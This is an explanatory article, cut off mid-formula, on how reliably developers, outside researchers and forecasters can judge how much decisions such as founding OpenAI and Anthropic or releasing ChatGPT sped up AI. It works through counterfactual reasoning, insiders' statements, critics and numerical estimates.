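# Reliability of expert and insider judgments of counterfactual AI acceleration

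## What it means to say a decision sped up AI

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier an event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) happens because of a decision than it would have happened without that decision. People ask how much a decision sped up AI when someone founds a laboratory, publishes a training method or releases a popular product. They asked this about OpenAI after it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they ask it about Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Many are interested in the effect on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Those who think AGI could be dangerous want to know how much preparation time a decision took away, while those who expect great benefits from AGI may see the same acceleration as a gain. The estimates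 come from the judgment of developers, outside researchers and forecasters, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision.

### Two dates, one of them missing

The quantity itself is a subtraction:

acceleration = date of the milestone without the decision − date of the milestone with the decision

A decision sped up AI if a milestone, such as the first widely used chatbot or AGI, arrives earlier because of it. If the milestone arrives in March 2030 and would otherwise have arrived in September 2030, the acceleration is six months. A negative number means that the decision caused a delay. Nearly all the difficulty lies in working out the baseline, which is the course of events without the decision.

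Statisticians have a standard account of that difficulty. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on a person or thing as the difference between the outcome that follows the treatment and the outcome that would have followed some alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes, which Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of Holland's examples, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course and takes a test at the end. Nobody can see the score that the same pupil would have got after the ordinary course.

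There are two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. The other is to give the treatment to some members of a large group and not to others, and compare the averages. This estimates the average effect on the group, but each individual's counterfactual is still "permanently missing" (*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, 2026).

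Comparing AI progress before and after a decision is not much help in judging the decision's effect, because the field moves too fast for anyone to assume that it would otherwise have stood still. There is also only one history of AI, so there is no history without the decision for comparison. Comparing laboratories with one another does not solve this problem, because they copy and compete with each other, and founding one changes what the others do.

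If a milestone has not yet been reached, its date with the decision and its date without it are both forecasts. Someone who would not be surprised by AGI in any of the next ten years can still coherently say that a product release moved it by three weeks, because an error common to both dates cancels out. But AGI's arrival will reveal only the date with the decision, so the claim will remain unchecked.

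### What a complete claim has to name

The claim that OpenAI sped up AI can be assessed only if it specifies a decision, a milestone and what rivals would have done without that decision.

A claim that a decision sped up AI has to specify the decision and what replaces it, because the effect of a cause, in Holland's words, is "always relative to another cause". Founding OpenAI, releasing ChatGPT, and publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, were separate decisions. A person could consistently think that the founding mattered a great deal and the release hardly at all.

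It also matters how one removes the decision from history. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses rules for counterfactuals that the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996, including specifying cause and effect clearly and rewriting as little history as possible. As an example, Virmajoki asks whether he would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If the oatmeal was missing because he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if his children had finished it, he would have had bread. Virmajoki does not think this is a serious worry, because one can imagine the oatmeal gone and everything else in place. That is harder to do with a laboratory. Without Anthropic, its founders would have been somewhere else, perhaps still at OpenAI, making that company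 faster, or perhaps at universities.

How much a decision sped up AI also depends on rivals. The acceleration is smaller if a rival would have done the same thing a little later, and larger if rivals spend more because of the decision. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued over both points with a critic in the comments under Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at something like $10 billion of additional investment in AI research. Christiano thought this unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do, and that gap would have closed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4. He thought it was better to ask how much investment had happened earlier because of the release, and how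 much earlier.

The critic then explained that the total in question was $200–500 billion a year, including what Google and Microsoft spend internally. Adding $10 billion to that total is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. This settled much of the disagreement, which had been partly about a quantity that neither had defined. Their estimates of the effect on AGI timing still differed several-fold, at one to four weeks versus eight to sixteen.

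A theory that market demand guaranteed a chatbot from somebody by the summer may also imply that the release one is trying to remove was guaranteed. A similar problem arose in economic history. Robert Fogel claimed that without railways the American economy of the 19th century would have grown only slightly more slowly. One possible support for this claim is that Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention strong enough to predict cars fifty years early should also predict railways. Virmajoki replies that one may remove a single event and keep the theory. That seems right, but anyone who does this should apply the theory evenly, not only to the rivals.

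### A product six months early, AGI a few weeks early

To see why the milestone matters so much, suppose a company called Alder releases a chat assistant in January. Its competitor Birch was on course to release an equally good one in July, and nobody else was close. The first widely used chat assistant has therefore arrived six months earlier than it would have without Alder.

Suppose also that Alder's success draws money and people into the field, so that research towards AGI runs 10 percent faster from January to July. In the world without Alder's release, Birch's product sets off the same boom in July, and from then on research goes at the same pace in both worlds. Alder's release therefore brings AGI forward by 10 percent of 26 weeks, or about two and a half weeks. It is true both that Alder sped up AI by six months, if the milestone is the first release of such a product, and that it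 sped up AI by less than three weeks, if the milestone is AGI.

The faster pace has to last for AGI to arrive more than six months sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* distinguishes an advancement, which moves all later events earlier by a fixed amount, from a speed-up, which multiplies the rate of progress. If AGI is W years away in the baseline and research permanently speeds up by a factor of g, AGI arrives W × (1 − 1/g) years sooner. If W is eight years and g is 1.1, the gain is nearly nine months. With the same g, the gain exceeds six months if AGI is more than five and a half years away in the baseline.

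Ord warns that bringing about a speed-up that was going to happen anyway is only an advancement. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. Anyone who says that Alder moved AGI by a year therefore needs to explain why Birch's release six months later would not have had the same lasting effect.

Computing power is the most likely place to find such a reason. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the length of software task that AI agents can complete, and concluded that its growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their model, the slowdown delayed agents that succeed on half of month-long tasks from 2029 to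 2033, and agents that succeed on 80 percent of them by seven years. Delays were longer for more distant milestones. The model leaves out the possibility that AI takes over AI research and progress stops depending on more chips, so the dates are less trustworthy than the pattern. The pattern also applies when computing power grows faster. If an early release persuaded investors to expand computing power faster for years, and a later release would not have, it could bring AGI forward by more than it brought the product forward.

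*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, gives a different argument for large effects. It answers the defence that others would soon have done the same work by objecting that progress is exponential for a time, so a small early step has large consequences later. This confuses a growing gap in capability with a growing gap in time. If an exponential curve shifts six months earlier, it is soon far above the old curve, but it still reaches every level exactly six months sooner. Even if AI speeds up AI research, a head start does not grow as long as the pace depends only on how far the field has got.

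A head start may well shrink over time, for the same reason that a delay can. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that pauses while its computing power keeps growing. When it resumes, it has more chips than it would have had at the same stage without the pause, so it makes up part of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start delays the next milestone by the full twelve months but the last one by only about five.

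Conjecture argues more convincingly that many people may each excuse a small acceleration, and that these accelerations add up. Ten decisions that each speed up AI by two and a half weeks would together speed it up by nearly six months, provided that they are not substitutes for one another.

### Who makes the estimates

An insider is someone who works for, leads or holds a stake in the organisation whose effect is in question. Insiders know when a product was ready, which projects the company dropped and what its leaders feared from competitors. They may know little more than anyone else about competitors' real plans, on which the baseline depends. Their interests can lead them to overstate or understate the company's effect. A founder gains from saying that the company changed everything when raising money, and from saying that somebody else would have done the same when critics call the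 company reckless. In the discussion around *A note about differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warned that motivated reasoning leads researchers to find their own work good on balance. Conjecture likewise observes that people gain money and prestige by finding arguments in favour of advancing AI, and asks for a higher standard of proof for such arguments.

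Outside researchers work from public information such as papers, release dates, spending and the history of other technologies, and do not see unreleased models or cancelled launches. Most have no financial stake in the outcome, but they do have reputations and loyalties. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say it probably would and liberals that it probably would not, and the answers followed ideology so closely that they could have served as a measure of it. The two groups disagreed about what would have happened without Reagan, not about how easily he might have died in 1981. Something similar may divide people over AI. Christiano attributed part of the dispute about ChatGPT to a general difference in outlook, since he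 tends to credit underlying conditions where the critic sees more chance.

Forecasters assign probabilities to dated questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. They know how often events of a given kind happen and how long they usually take, though they may know little about any one laboratory. The prospect of a good score encourages accuracy on ordinary questions, but it is a weak incentive on counterfactual questions, which usually cannot be scored (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim*).

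All of these people can make well-documented errors. One is anchoring, where a first number or starting point pulls a later estimate towards it. Someone who has just heard "ten years" will tend to name an earlier date for AGI than someone who has just heard "fifty".

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed before it was known. Now that many companies offer chatbots, people can easily feel that chatbots were bound to appear about when they did, and therefore that no single release made much difference.

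Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts in a way that favours one's own interests or self-image. It does not require lying, since an engineer may sincerely remember competitors as being only weeks behind.

### What reliability can mean here

Nobody can check these estimates against the truth, so reliability has to mean something weaker. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) faced the same problem with US-China relations in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, and settled for what they called a silver standard instead of a gold one. They estimated how far experts' views of the present and future would shift if some past event had gone differently. For instance, they estimated that if Taiwan had spent more on its defence, experts in the school of thought most alarmed by China would have lowered their probability of Chinese military aggression within ten years only from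 39 to 32 percent. Several supposed turning points looked minor by this measure. But they supplied the probabilities themselves, after interviewing 15 experts and reading the work of many more. The method also measures what people believe about the past, and those beliefs may be wrong.

For AI, one test of these judgments is whether different judges agree. If people with different information and interests give similar estimates, that is some evidence that the estimates are right. If their estimates are far apart, at least some of them are badly wrong. Agreement is weak evidence when the judges have read the same earlier estimate or share an outlook, as Tetlock's conservatives did when they agreed with one another about Reagan.

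Another test is whether a judge's estimate stays the same when the question is reworded. "How much later would AGI have come without ChatGPT?" and "How much sooner will AGI come because of ChatGPT?" should get the same number, and a judge who gives two different numbers doesn't have a settled estimate. Tetlock proposes checks of this kind for events too rare to score. For example, someone who thinks a paralysing car accident is as likely in the next week as in the next year has made a mistake, and we can see that without waiting for an accident. Tetlock treats coherence as necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist in the audience, doubted that it was even necessary, since a slightly incoherent forecaster could still be pretty good.

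Such checks are also easy to get wrong. In the ChatGPT dispute, Christiano complained that if every important product and decision were credited as generously as the critic credited ChatGPT, the effects would explain the variation in AI investment many times over. A later comment corrected the arithmetic by adding the variances of the causes instead of their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it $10 billion up or down.

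A whole profession could pass both tests and still share the same mistake. Detecting it requires similar cases where researchers can measure the counterfactual. Some studies use a control group of comparable people or tasks that don't receive the treatment. Others use simulations, which can be rerun with one thing changed. In FOCUS, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilisations compete. They save a game at turn 60, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the altered game continue. Forecasters read a report on turn 60, learn of the change and predict what follows, and their predictions are checked against what happens in the altered game.

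A good score in Freeciv doesn't guarantee a good estimate of what OpenAI's rivals would have done. The game's civilisations follow fixed rules, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

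## What developers say about their own effect on the pace of AI

AI developers accused of speeding up AI usually answer that someone else would have done the same thing, that their own company made little difference, or that it made the outcome safer. Occasionally they admit that they sped things up, but hardly any estimate by how many weeks or months. Their statements are still useful because they show what each speaker assumes would have happened otherwise, and because a few go against the speaker's own interest.

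### "It would have happened anyway"

Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the email. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI seven months later. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains that the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

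Altman wrote this privately, before he had a company to defend, so he probably believed it, although he was also pitching a project to a very rich man. Even if nobody can stop AI, OpenAI could still have affected when it arrives. Altman's plan was for somebody to build AGI before Google. If Google was going to build it in 2035, then unless the plan slowed Google down, for instance by hiring its researchers, it could succeed only by speeding AI up so that another laboratory built AGI before 2035.

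Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, gave a similar defence in May 2023, when he left Google and began speaking publicly about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. By calling it an excuse, Hinton suggested that he was not fully convinced. He also did not say how much later somebody else would have done the work, which spans several decades. The delay might have been one year or fifteen.

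It is easy to overlook how long it might take for someone else to do the same work. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2023, the host asked Amodei what he would have said if the American government had asked him, as a physicist in the Second World War, to contribute irreplaceable research to the atomic bomb. Amodei didn't see much choice in a war against the Nazis, and added that one had to assume somebody would do it within ten years or so, which is a very long time in a war.

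Amodei was more careful about his own company. Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI who would otherwise have gone into finance. Amodei replied that this was one of many side effects of building the most advanced models, along with causing more AI chips to be made. He thought a lot of it would have happened anyway, because machine learning was already as fashionable as finance had been twenty years earlier, but some of it would not. This is a better version of the argument because it allows for partial replacement, but Amodei didn't indicate how large each part was.

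By September 2026, Amodei was describing the alternative in starker terms, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or simply places it in the hands of authoritarian powers. These are different baselines, because people miss out on the benefits if nobody builds AI or somebody builds it late, while authoritarian powers can get it only if somebody builds it. He may have meant that each is a risk. Either way, he seems to be imagining that all the democratic countries stop, which is a much bigger change than removing Anthropic and leaving OpenAI and Google in place.

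### "We changed little"

Patel also asked Amodei how Anthropic had contributed to the industry's growth. Amodei said that there were some downsides, but that "we didn't cause the big acceleration" of late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT took off. He thought Google's reaction might have been ten times more important than anything else. Once the field had changed, he said, Anthropic did a lot to stay at the frontier.

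Anthropic did not release ChatGPT, but its claim about its own effect depends on whether "we" means the company or the people who founded it. Amodei and several of his co-founders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends. The effect on the pace of AI could be much larger if we imagine history without these people, and not only without their company.

The remark about Google is also awkward for Anthropic, because it implies that a company could speed AI up by reacting to ChatGPT, and Anthropic reacted too. Anthropic had only about 150 employees at the time, so its reaction was no doubt far smaller than Google's. But Amodei told Patel in the same conversation that the acceleration was driven mainly by the growing amount of money in the field, and Anthropic was raising a lot of money.

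Holden Karnofsky has made the most detailed case that people like him have little effect on the pace of AI. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours podcast *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (25 and 28 July 2025), host Rob Wiblin asked him whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought AI progress would slow, mostly because Anthropic's researchers would no longer be working on it.

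Karnofsky then considered a more extreme case, in which everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and would ideally like it to go much slower stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because plenty of companies that want to win and do not share his worries would take the investment and much of the talent. The field would move somewhat slower because it would lose the people who work on capabilities out of concern for safety. Karnofsky would like AI to move slower, other things being equal, but he thinks this withdrawal would be bad on balance.

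Karnofsky thinks mutual distrust explains almost none of the race between AI companies, although many people believe that every company would gladly slow down if the others did. He argues that too many of the people involved do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. In his view, Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. He also thinks his own withdrawal would not be a sign that people with very different views were about to withdraw too.

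This is a plausible account of 2025, when the rivals already had their money, chips and staff. It is much less informative about what would have happened if worried people had stayed out from the start. Altman's email shows that OpenAI was founded partly out of unease about Google, and without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT for Google to react to. Leaving the race after it had begun should therefore have a smaller effect than never helping to start it.

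Karnofsky's word "slight" is also vague. If AGI was four years away in July 2025, and the withdrawal would have slowed research by 5 percent from then on, AGI would have taken 4 ÷ 0.95 years, or about eleven weeks longer. That is well above the one to four weeks Christiano gave for the effect of ChatGPT's release, and within his critic's range of eight to sixteen. Karnofsky could therefore be right that the effect is slight and still agree with people who think developers have a worrying influence on timing.

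Anthropic has also been moving faster since Karnofsky spoke. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, so this is better evidence than a company's word. But they compared Anthropic with its own past, not with a world without Anthropic. They attributed much of the change to help from AI, and Amodei says that AI has begun to help build its successors across the industry. If rivals have sped up for the same reason, removing Anthropic might have no more effect on the pace of AI than before.

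### "We made the outcome safer"

Anthropic's main defence of its existence is about danger and not about dates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the idea that led to the company's founding, which was that by operating responsibly it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. This is the race to the top, Anthropic's name for its claim that a careful leading company pushes rivals to adopt better safety practices. It has the same form as a claim about acceleration:

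risk reduction = risk without Anthropic − risk with Anthropic

A company could speed up AI and still reduce risk overall if its safety improvements outweighed the harm from the lost time. Amodei accepts this downside, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Amodei expects other companies to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee the industry better when Anthropic shares what it knows about the risks. His most concrete example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In 2023 he told Patel that this had happened with interpretability,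 the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic used its interpretability work to attract recruits, and other organisations eventually took up interpretability too.

Other developers might eventually have started looking inside their models without Anthropic, because interest in doing so would probably have grown as models became more powerful. Developers can also be interested in the practice without adopting it, and adopting it may not make AI less dangerous.

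In October 2026, Amodei also answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), one was to hold back the company's powerful Mythos models, which it had in February but did not make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months.

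Delaying release by four months is a real sacrifice, but it is less clear that the delay slowed progress towards AGI, since Anthropic had the models all along and could presumably use them in its own research. Anthropic's lead is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it changed little. If the next company was several months behind, and would have gone no faster without Anthropic, then Anthropic brought models of that kind forward by several months.

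A smaller lead would imply a smaller direct effect on the pace of AI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the web forum LessWrong, interprets the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. This would leave little time for that research, but it would also mean that Anthropic's models arrive less than a month before a competitor's. Anyone who agrees, and also thinks that Anthropic has greatly accelerated AI, has to attribute most of the acceleration to its influence on other companies. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which carries more weight coming from a critic than it would from Anthropic.

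Amodei also argues that extra time was less valuable in the past. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a head start in 2023 may have done little harm, provided it moved every later event forward by the same amount. Researchers would still have just as much time between the first models worth studying and the first very dangerous ones, though legislators would have had less time to prepare. But if the 2023 boom also brought in money and chips that have made progress faster ever since, it shortened the period Amodei considers most valuable.

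### "We did speed things up"

In June 2023, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in New Delhi that he lost sleep over the idea that the company had already done something really bad by launching ChatGPT seven months earlier. He called the idea hypothetical. He was worried that the system might have contained something OpenAI had not understood, and was not estimating how much the launch had sped up AI development.

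Elon Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow down. Musk was partly admitting his own role, since he helped to found OpenAI, but he was also blaming two competitors of xAI, one of which had just defeated him in a lawsuit.

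In that lawsuit Musk accused Altman and others of enriching themselves by straying from OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He testified that he had given the company $38 million of essentially free funding, which it used to create a business worth $800 billion, as Legum (2026) reported in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. This claim is about his effect on OpenAI and leaves open how much OpenAI affected the pace of AI. Musk was also asking for $134 billion in damages, which gave him a strong reason to make his contribution sound decisive. OpenAI has since raised tens of billions of dollars from others, some of whom might have funded it earlier if he had not. The jury rejected his case in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict did not address how fast AI had developed.

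The clearest admission comes from Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, who wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November that the company had "significantly accelerated the AI race". Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic speeds up AI by advancing the frontier itself and by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation). Zarkesh writes that Anthropic also adds to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Zarkesh does not estimate the total acceleration in months. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with useful safety research, important precedents and costly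 decisions.

Zarkesh had once been proud of the work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have made the world worse. Statements like this deserve extra weight, because people rarely make them unless they believe them. A denial tells us little if nearly everyone would offer one. As an example with made-up figures, suppose half of all AI executives privately think their company hardly sped up AI, and the other half think it sped AI up a lot. Of those who think the effect was small, 95 percent say so in public and 5 percent claim a large effect, perhaps to impress investors. Of those who think it was large, 70 percent say in public that it was small and 30 percent admit what they believe. Someone who hears an executive deny a large effect should then lower the probability that the executive privately believes in one only from 50 to 42 percent, while someone who hears an admission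 should raise it to 86 percent.

Even a sincere admission is evidence only of what the speaker believes. Zarkesh may know no more than Karnofsky does about what Google would have done without Anthropic. It can also be hard to tell whether a statement serves the speaker's interests. Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field is against his interest, because critics accuse Anthropic of accelerating it. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors like to hear that a company is ahead. The remark is also less damaging to him than a figure for the acceleration would have been.

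### Influence on rivals' safety and on their speed

Anthropic's leaders have been much more confident that the company influences its rivals on safety than on speed, though one might expect it to do both. Amodei calls the effects of the race to the top "very strong". On speed, he said in 2023 that Anthropic was bidding things up at the margin, and in 2026 he acknowledged an effect without estimating its size. Karnofsky thinks that rivals will copy cheap safety measures, but that they would race on almost as fast if Anthropic left. The asymmetry is milder than a hostile reader might expect, since Amodei does count acceleration as a downside.

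Both claims could be true. Rivals may already be going as fast as their money and chips allow because they fear one another, in which case one more competitor adds little. They may also have neglected safety so badly that a single good example changes a lot. Karnofsky stresses that some safety measures are cheap. If Anthropic can show that a measure makes models much safer at very little cost, its competitors have little reason not to copy it, and they can copy safety tests even when they lack the chips to go faster.

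The mechanism Amodei describes should also push rivals to move faster. Some candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices, but others surely choose it because it has some of the best models, and they can tell OpenAI so. Karnofsky's argument that rivals would recruit more easily if Anthropic slowed down makes sense only if being at the frontier attracts people. Customers probably care even more about how well a model works. Zarkesh says Anthropic once aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing progress forward as desirable. Anthropic would have had little reason for its earlier restraint unless people there thought that getting ahead would speed up the others.

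It would also be inconsistent to say that others would have done Anthropic's capabilities work anyway, but not its safety work. Karnofsky considers replacement in safety work too. He told 80,000 Hours that when safety staff leave a company, it tends to replace them with people from capabilities. He therefore warned that a safety researcher who joins a less careful company may just be offsetting this shift of staff into safety. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's founders had not started the company, other people would probably have done some of its safety research.

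Showing that Anthropic has had a large influence on safety would require dated examples. For each practice, it would help to know when Anthropic adopted it, when OpenAI and Google did, and whether they were already planning it before they lost job candidates over it. Good practices that Anthropic did not adopt would serve as a comparison. If rivals took those up just as quickly, growing concern about AI probably explains more than Anthropic's example does. Cases where Anthropic retreated would also help. Zarkesh notes that it dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. If its example is as powerful as Amodei thinks, rivals' commitments should have weakened too, which would count against the race to the top.

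Showing that Anthropic had a small influence on speed would require rivals' budgets, chip orders and launch schedules from shortly before and after its major releases, and the reasons their executives gave one another for any changes. If OpenAI was already using all the computing power it could get, a new model from Anthropic could hardly have made it use more, though it might have changed what OpenAI used it for. If executives brought a launch forward because of Anthropic's model, then Anthropic did influence speed. Nearly all of this evidence is inside the rival companies, so METR's access to Anthropic does not provide it, and Anthropic's leaders do not have it.

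### Interests on both sides

Karnofsky's financial interest is unusually large. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and the sister of Dario Amodei. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens, or conceivably hundreds, of millions of dollars. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that concern about this was totally legitimate and that people should not trust him. He said he had never cared about money and that Anthropic's success would not really change how he lives, but he did not expect anyone to believe this. He would rather people asked whether his arguments make sense, what he might know that they don't, and what might be distorting his views. He thinks money is a major source of bias, but not completely different from ideology, since most people have some agenda.

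Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information they would need to judge whether a company is acting reasonably. Karnofsky agreed that this was just the way of the world. But it is a serious problem for his estimate, which depends on how much of the money and talent rivals would take over. Outsiders can follow the argument that rivals would do this, but they cannot check the amount. His openness about his stake does not make his estimate more accurate, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that disclosure helps much.

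Other motives may influence insiders more than money does. Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's own acceleration. For people who see themselves as altruists, considering that their work may be harmful is also painful. Zarkesh did not appreciate the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. It would distort judgments of Anthropic's effect, because someone who believes that rivals care only about winning will conclude that those rivals would have raced without Anthropic and that the world is safer with Anthropic in front.

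Some critics don't dispute what developers say would have happened without them, but still object to their conduct. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) says AI company leaders excuse themselves by arguing that they can't stop the train, but can race more safely than the competition. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res and is a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, does not claim to know whether racing more safely is wrong. He argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances. Developers compare their actions with a world in which their company never existed, while Soares compares them with a world in which they used their money and influence to stop the race. By his comparison, a company that hardly sped AI up might still have missed a chance to slow it down.

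Dave Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that his proposals for slowing AI down all benefit Anthropic. Karpf also denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable. This is a good reply to anyone who says that nobody could have slowed AI down, but a weak one to Karnofsky, who can agree that regulation might have worked and still think that, without it, other companies would have filled the gap.

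Critics also have commitments that may bias their judgments. Soares co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so he has staked much of his reputation on the danger. Karpf often criticises the manifestos of technology executives. Zarkesh had left a job at Anthropic and was trying to persuade former colleagues to trust OpenAI more and to cooperate on slowing down. Their concessions are therefore more informative than their complaints, just as Amodei's admission is more informative than his defence. Karpf doubts that anybody can read Amodei neutrally. He writes that readers who already regard Amodei as the good guy of AI will see responsible leadership, and those who think he is a huckster will see more of the same.

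## Researchers' estimates of how much OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI

Researchers outside the companies have been more willing than developers to quantify the acceleration, mostly in LessWrong comment threads in 2023. Their guesses range from a few days to seven years, but they were not all answering the same question.

| Who made the guess | Decision removed from history | Milestone | How much sooner it came |
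|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | Releasing ChatGPT | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano's critic | Releasing ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on a plan for reducing AI risk | Founding Anthropic | Advanced AI, through earlier product releases | 3–5 months |
| A commenter on OpenAI's record | OpenAI's product releases | Similar products from Google and others | About 6 months |
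| Another commenter on OpenAI's record | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | ChatGPT-like capabilities | 3–7 years |

None of these people had much confidence in their numbers. Christiano called the figure for his own work a wild guess, his critic admitted to huge uncertainty, and the commenter who gave three to seven years offered it as a rough estimate and asked for better-informed ones.

Adding the rows together would also be a mistake. A participant in the RLHF thread gave the example of two co-founders, each of whom would have given up without the other. The company would not exist if either had been absent, so adding their separate effects counts the company's effect twice.

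### From $10 billion to a few weeks

The most detailed calculation is in the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where the critic estimated that ChatGPT's release led to $10 billion of extra AI investment. When pressed, the critic guessed that total investment of $200–500 billion varies by about 50 percent between years, and that half of this variation depends on which products take off. The product-dependent half would be $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that. The critic thought that even 40 percent would not be crazy for the most successful AI product to date, which had also set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic started from $10 billion and worked out what share it would have to be, so the calculation shows only that the figure is compatible with the critic's other guesses.

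Another participant thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on it, but these companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The participant suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding the critic's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, which makes $10 billion nearly 7 percent of the total instead of 2 to 5 percent.

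Christiano accepted the 2 to 5 percent and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He did not show his working, but he said the answer depended on things like how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter. A simple formula gives similar numbers:

time gained = share of progress due to money × ln(1 + extra investment) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth of investment)

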